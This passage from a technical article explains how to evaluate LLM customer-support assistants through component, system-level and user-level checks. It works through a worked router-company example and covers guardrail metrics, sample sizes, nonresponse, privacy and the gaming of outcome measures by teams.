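### A task for each level

| Level | Task | Question at the router company |
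|---|---|---|
| Component metric | Locate a fault | Did the retriever find the right page, and did the page reach the model? |
| System-level check | Block known errors before release | Does the answer cite a page for the customer's router? |
| User-level check | Decide whether a change helped | Does the connection work seven days later? |

*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) similarly distinguishes tests before release, which catch failures the team already knows about, from monitoring afterwards, which finds new ones. It suggests running the same automatic checks at both stages. If answers pass a format check 99% of the time in testing but only 90% with customers, the test questions probably differ from what customers ask.

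Nubank, a bank with more than 100 million customers, develops its support agents in much this way. In *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that answers questions about card deliveries. LLM judges check each new version for specific faults, and the team drops versions that do badly. It tests the others in randomized comparisons, first on 1% of customers and then on larger shares. When a judge finds a fault, engineers correct the responsible part of the prompt and retest immediately. Results from customers take longer but reveal problems that the judges missed.

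Among the versions that reached customers, those with fewer faults had higher satisfaction scores. The two that reduced the fault rate most, by about 20 to 25 percentage points, raised satisfaction by 37 points. A version that barely reduced faults had little effect on satisfaction. But customers give these ratings straight after the conversation, and Nubank's other main measure, the self-service rate, is a form of deflection. The results therefore show that the judges predicted other proxies well. The results also exclude the versions that the judges rejected, some of which might have done well with customers.

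*From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta uses an offline score to choose which versions of an assistant to test in experiments. A classifier first predicts from an answer whether the user will return within six hours. A further step converts differences in the classifier's score into expected changes in engagement. In 113 later comparisons, the raw score confidently predicted the wrong direction 31 times, while the converted score never did. But the converted score was less accurate when the two versions used models of similar capability. The evidence for a launch still comes from randomized experiments, which measure engagement over seven days, also a proxy.

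### How often published evaluations reach users

Few published evaluations cover all three levels. Zhao, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, reviewed 157 studies of RAG systems in health care that appeared between January 2024 and May 2026:

| What the study included | Number of studies | Share |
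|---|---|---|
| A separate test of retrieval | 47 | 29.9% |
| A test of whether citations were correct | 12 | 7.6% |
| A pilot or study with users | 17 | 10.8% |
| A prospective clinical study | 2 | 1.3% |
| Real-world deployment or later monitoring | 3 | 1.9% |

The categories overlap, and 140 studies (89.2%) did not evaluate the system with users, in a clinic or after deployment. The other 17 may not all count as user-level checks, because a pilot can measure whether clinicians find a tool easy to use without measuring what happened to patients. People evaluated the system in 94 studies, but a doctor who grades an answer is doing a system-level check.

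More than two thirds of the studies also lacked a separate test of retrieval, although every system relied on it. Zhao and colleagues warn that teams grading only final answers may credit better retrieval for a gain that came from a new prompt, or blame the language model for a fault in how the system splits documents.

### Guardrails and the overall evaluation criterion

An experiment often improves some measures and worsens others, so a team should decide beforehand how to weigh them. One approach is to define an overall evaluation criterion (OEC), a single measure of whether the change succeeded. It can be one metric or a weighted sum of several:

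$$\text{OEC} = \sum_i w_i M_i$$

where M_i is the value of a metric and w_i its weight. Kohavi, Tang and Xu (2020), in *Metrics for Experimentation and the Overall Evaluation Criterion*, explain that metrics for experiments must be measurable within the experiment and sensitive enough to be useful. At Microsoft, the OEC should also indicate long-term value and user satisfaction, according to Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues (2017), in *A Dirty Dozen*.

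A weighted sum can hide harm to users. Suppose a new version raises the helpfulness score by 6 points but lowers the share of problems solved by 3 points. With equal weights, the OEC rises by 1.5 points. It would fall only if the share of problems solved had more than two thirds of the weight. The router company can avoid this by using the share of problems solved alone as its OEC.

A guardrail metric is a measure that must not get worse while a team improves another one. Because scores vary by chance, the team sets a margin and requires the data to rule out a larger decline. Suppose the margin for correct citations is 1 percentage point. A change with a 95% interval from −0.6 to +0.4 points passes, but one with an interval from −1.5 to +0.9 fails because the true decline could exceed the margin.

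Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, give the rule that Spotify uses. It recommends releasing a change only if all four conditions hold:

1. At least one success metric is significantly better.
2. Every guardrail metric passes its margin test.
3. No success, guardrail or other monitored metric is significantly worse.
4. No test of the experiment's quality finds a fault.

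The last condition includes a check on group sizes. If a company assigns customers evenly but has records for 10,000 in one group and 9,500 in the other, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The company may be losing records from one group, and the customers who remain in the two groups may no longer be comparable.

Each additional guardrail makes it harder for a good version to pass. With ten independent guardrails and an 80% chance of passing each one, a harmless version passes all ten only 11% of the time. Schultzberg and colleagues correct for this by giving every test a smaller chance of missing a good version. For a rule with one or more success metrics and three guardrails, a 20% limit on the overall chance of missing a good version becomes 5% per test, which requires about two thirds more users. It is therefore better to use a few important guardrails than a long list.

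A failed guardrail can trigger a review instead of stopping a release. *AgentX* (2026) describes a system that automatically tests changes to recommender systems. It blocks a change for severe deterioration, sends moderate deterioration to a person for review, and only monitors some other measures. The router company could block any version that gives dangerous electrical advice, review a small decline in correct citations, and only monitor answer length.

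### A release decision

Suppose the router company has a new version of its assistant, with a different retriever. It passes the checks before release, so the company randomly assigns customers to the old or the new version. After seven days, it obtains follow-up answers from 10,000 customers in each group:

| Measure | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness (answers that the judge passes) | 82% | 88% |
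| Recall@10 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Citations of the right document | 91% | 84% |
| Problems solved after seven days | 64% | 61% |

The 95% interval for the change in problems solved, in percentage points, is

$$-3 \pm 196\sqrt{\frac{0.64 \times 0.36}{10{,}000} + \frac{0.61 \times 0.39}{10{,}000}}$$

or about −4.3 to −1.7.

The company should keep the old version. The new one solves fewer problems, even at the favorable end of the interval. The decline in correct citations also far exceeds any reasonable margin. The gains in helpfulness and recall cannot make up for these losses, because the company wanted them only as signs that customers were getting more help.

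The experiment left about 300 more customers with an unsolved problem than giving everyone the old version would have. This is a good reason to begin with a small share of customers, as Nubank does, and to set a rule in advance for stopping early if the results are very bad.

The citation check should have caught the fault before any customer saw it. It missed the fault because the engineers' test questions included the exact router version, which customers often leave out. The company should add real questions from this experiment to the test set.

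### Finding the cause

The totals show that the new version does worse, but not why. To find out, the team links the records of each conversation through a shared ID number. These records include the version of the assistant, the customer's router, the pages found, the context the model received, the citation, the judge's verdict and the follow-up answer. *A Unified Evaluation Spine for LLMs and Agentic Systems* (Arora, Avaiya and colleagues, 2026) describes AuditKIT, an evaluation program that joins evidence only through identifiers the user names and will not attach an average to an individual case. An average recall@10 of 0.90, for example, cannot show whether the retriever found the right page for a particular customer.

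In each group, 2,000 customers have a router that exists in two versions with almost the same name. The joined records show that the damage is concentrated among them:

| Customers | Right document cited, old → new | Problem solved, old → new |
|---|---|---|
| Router with two versions (2,000 per group) | 85% → 48% | 60% → 41% |
| Other routers (8,000 per group) | 92.5% → 93% | 65% → 66% |

The team can then follow the right page through each step for these 2,000 customers:

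| Step | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Right page among the first ten results | 1,840 | 1,960 |
| Right page in the context | 1,800 | 1,940 |
| Page for the other router version in the context | 500 | 1,700 |
| Right page cited | 1,700 | 960 |
| Problem solved | 1,200 | 820 |

The new retriever finds the right page more often, so recall alone would not expose the fault. But it also finds the page for the other version much more often, and the language model then mixes up the two. The judge has only the question and a clear answer to go on, so it passes the answer. These answers would probably count as effective use of evidence in the table from the RAG-X study, because the context contained the right page and the answer followed one of the retrieved pages.

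To test this explanation, the engineers can rerun the 980 conversations in which the new version of the assistant had the right page but didn't cite it, leaving out the page for the other router version. If most answers now cite the right page, the team could filter pages by the router on the customer's account, or have the assistant ask which router the customer owns. Either change may have side effects, so the team would then need to run another randomized comparison.

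The team should split the results only by something that the new version could not have changed, such as which router a customer owns. Suppose it instead splits them by whether the answer cited the right page:

| | Old version: problems solved | New version: problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Right page cited | 68.5% of 9,100 | 69% of 8,400 |
| Other answers | 18.5% of 900 | 19% of 1,600 |
| All answers | 64% of 10,000 | 61% of 10,000 |

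The new version looks slightly better in both of the upper rows but solves fewer problems overall, because more of its answers are in the second row. Dmitriev and colleagues describe a similar case at Bing. They split users by whether they had seen extra links under a search result, and sessions per user rose in both groups but not overall, because the change being tested had affected who saw the links. They also warn against splitting the data repeatedly until something looks significant, since about one in 20 comparisons will look significant by chance.

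### When the results agree and disagree

| | Users do better | Users do worse |
|---|---|---|
| **System-level results improve** | Release the change and keep following up with a sample of users | Keep the old version, find what the checks missed and add a check for it |
| **System-level results do not improve** | Look for harm that users can't notice; if there is none, release the change and correct the checks | Reject the change and use component metrics to locate the fault |

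If both system-level and user-level results improve, the team can release the change, but the next version may raise the same score in a different way.

When scores improve but users do worse, evaluators should go by the users' results, as in the router example. OpenAI had no results of this kind for its GPT-4o update, because its user data consisted mostly of ratings and usage.

When user-level results improve but a system-level check does not, deciding which to trust takes judgment, because the check may be wrong or may have found real harm. *SkillChain* (2026) tested an assistant that answers questions about images for an online shop. In one category of open-ended requests, a new version gained almost nothing on the judge's score, but human annotators strongly preferred its answers. *SkillChain* concludes that the judge underestimated the improvement. The annotators were not customers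 with a need to meet, so their preference is a reason to examine the judge but does not prove that the new version helped customers.

At Nubank, a version based on GPT-5 failed the check for concise answers more often than one based on GPT-4.1. It did better on the other checks and with customers, so the extra words apparently did little harm. A decline in correct citations would be more serious, because customers might not discover the mistake until later. If the router company solved 2% more problems but sent more people to the wrong page, a person should review those answers before release.

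Some results are too uncertain to place in the table. Dmitriev and colleagues report an experiment on Microsoft's MSN website in which page views rose by 0.5%. A change of that size would have mattered to the business, but the experiment could reliably detect only changes of 7.8% or more. The router company would have the same problem with 500 customers in each group. Its interval would extend about 6 points either way, so the company could easily mistake a 3-point loss for no change.

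### Are outcomes too slow and noisy?

Teams often object that they can't wait for outcomes or collect enough of them. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change from p₁ to p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, the number of users needed in each group is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{7.85\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

| Change in problems solved | Follow-ups needed in each group |
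|---|---|
| 64% to 65% | 36,000 |
| 64% to 66% | 9,000 |
| 64% to 69% | 1,400 |
| 64% to 74% | 330 |

Detecting a change half as large requires about four times as many users. If only half the customers answer, a company has to contact about 18,000 in each group to detect a 2-point change. Few companies can do this for every new prompt.

System-level checks can narrow thirty prompts to one or two for user-level testing, and the team can test several small changes together as one release. If the release does harm, it will take longer to find the responsible change, though joining system-level and user-level records helps. Combining follow-ups with a judge's verdicts, as in prediction-powered inference, also slightly reduces the number of follow-up calls needed.

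The seven-day wait is no longer than the one Meta accepts for engagement. A quicker measure of activity may not be a safe substitute, because the bug at Bing raised both queries and revenue by making search results worse.

### What if many users don't answer?

Customers who answer a follow-up may differ from those who don't. In the release example, suppose the company had contacted 20,000 people in each group to get 10,000 answers. If it knew nothing about those who didn't answer, the true share of problems solved with the old version could be from 32% to 82%.

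Missing answers are less likely to distort the comparison between versions than either percentage alone. If half of each group answered, the new version's solve rate would have to be 3 points higher than the old version's among customers who didn't answer to cancel its 3-point loss among those who did. This is possible, but the team would need a reason to expect it. It can look for one by comparing repeat contacts, which it has for everyone, and by trying harder to reach a random few hundred of the customers who didn't answer.

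Unequal response rates are a greater danger. In an experiment on MSN, Microsoft added slides to a picture panel, and engagement seemed to fall. Some people had used the panel so much that a filter misclassified them as bots and removed them from the data. After the team corrected the filter, the data showed a large increase in engagement. At the router company, customers whose problem was solved might ignore the follow-up, so a better version could have more of its successes missing from the data.

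AuditKIT marks a missing result as unscored instead of counting it as a failure. The router company should do the same with unanswered follow-ups and report how many there were in each group.

Follow-ups also raise privacy questions, because the joined records connect a household's complaints, equipment and contact details. Nubank removes or masks names and other direct identifiers and limits who can see conversation logs and for how long. Its contracts forbid model suppliers to train on the data. The router company's analysts need a conversation number and a yes-or-no outcome, but not a name or an address. The company can ask permission to follow up, contact only a random sample, and delete the link to the customer once the calls end. Asking permission will reduce the response rate, so the company has to balance privacy against more complete data.

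### Can a team game the outcome measure?

People can game user-level measures too. For example, Gupta and colleagues point out that a team can raise satisfaction with its AI agent by sending difficult or frustrated customers to human staff.

Suppose the assistant solves 80% of 700 customers' easy problems and 40% of 300 customers' hard ones, or 68% overall. If the team sends all the hard cases to staff, the assistant's rate rises to 80% without any improvement in its answers. Nubank's results don't look like this, because the share of customers served without staff rose for four of its five agents and fell by only 1.5 points for the fifth.

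The router company can prevent the trick by counting every customer in the group to which it first assigned them, including those who later spoke to staff. Handing over a hard case may still be the right decision, and with this method it counts as a success if the customer's problem gets solved. The company can also use the share of customers sent to staff as a guardrail.

The wording and timing of the follow-up matter too. The company will record more successes if it asks "Did the assistant fix your connection?" a minute after a restart than if it asks "Does your internet work?" a week later. It should choose the question, the date and the list of people to contact before the experiment starts, and have someone outside the assistant's team make the calls.

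### What a small team can do

A team with a few hundred conversations a month can't detect a 2-point change, but with a few hundred follow-ups in each group, it can detect a change of roughly 10 points. For smaller changes, it should accept that it doesn't know the effect and prefer the version that is cheaper, simpler or easier to reverse.

A team can learn a lot from 100 random follow-ups a month, even without a comparison group. A fault that affects 3% of conversations has a 95% chance of appearing at least once among 100. If 36 of the customers still have their problem, the team can read those 36 conversations and note where each one went wrong.

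The follow-up can be short. In its pilot, NIST asked users whether they were satisfied, and whether they would cook the recommended meal or take the recommended trip and why. The router company could ask customers whether their internet works, what they did after reading the answer, and whether they had to get help elsewhere.

Each fault found this way can become a test that every new version has to pass. The team can use simulated customers in these tests, though they tend to be easier to help than real ones. To have a judge look for the fault automatically, the team will need labelled examples, and Gupta and colleagues report that a few hundred are enough.

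Those labels can also show that a judge is less accurate than always giving the more common verdict. One of Nubank's judges, which used a short hand-written prompt, was right 69% of the time about whether the agent had verified what the customer told it. Always giving the more common verdict would have been right 78% of the time. An automatically rewritten prompt raised the judge's accuracy to 89%. But the test set had only 27 conversations, 30% of the 90 that were labelled, so the judge with the new prompt got just three more right than the constant verdict.
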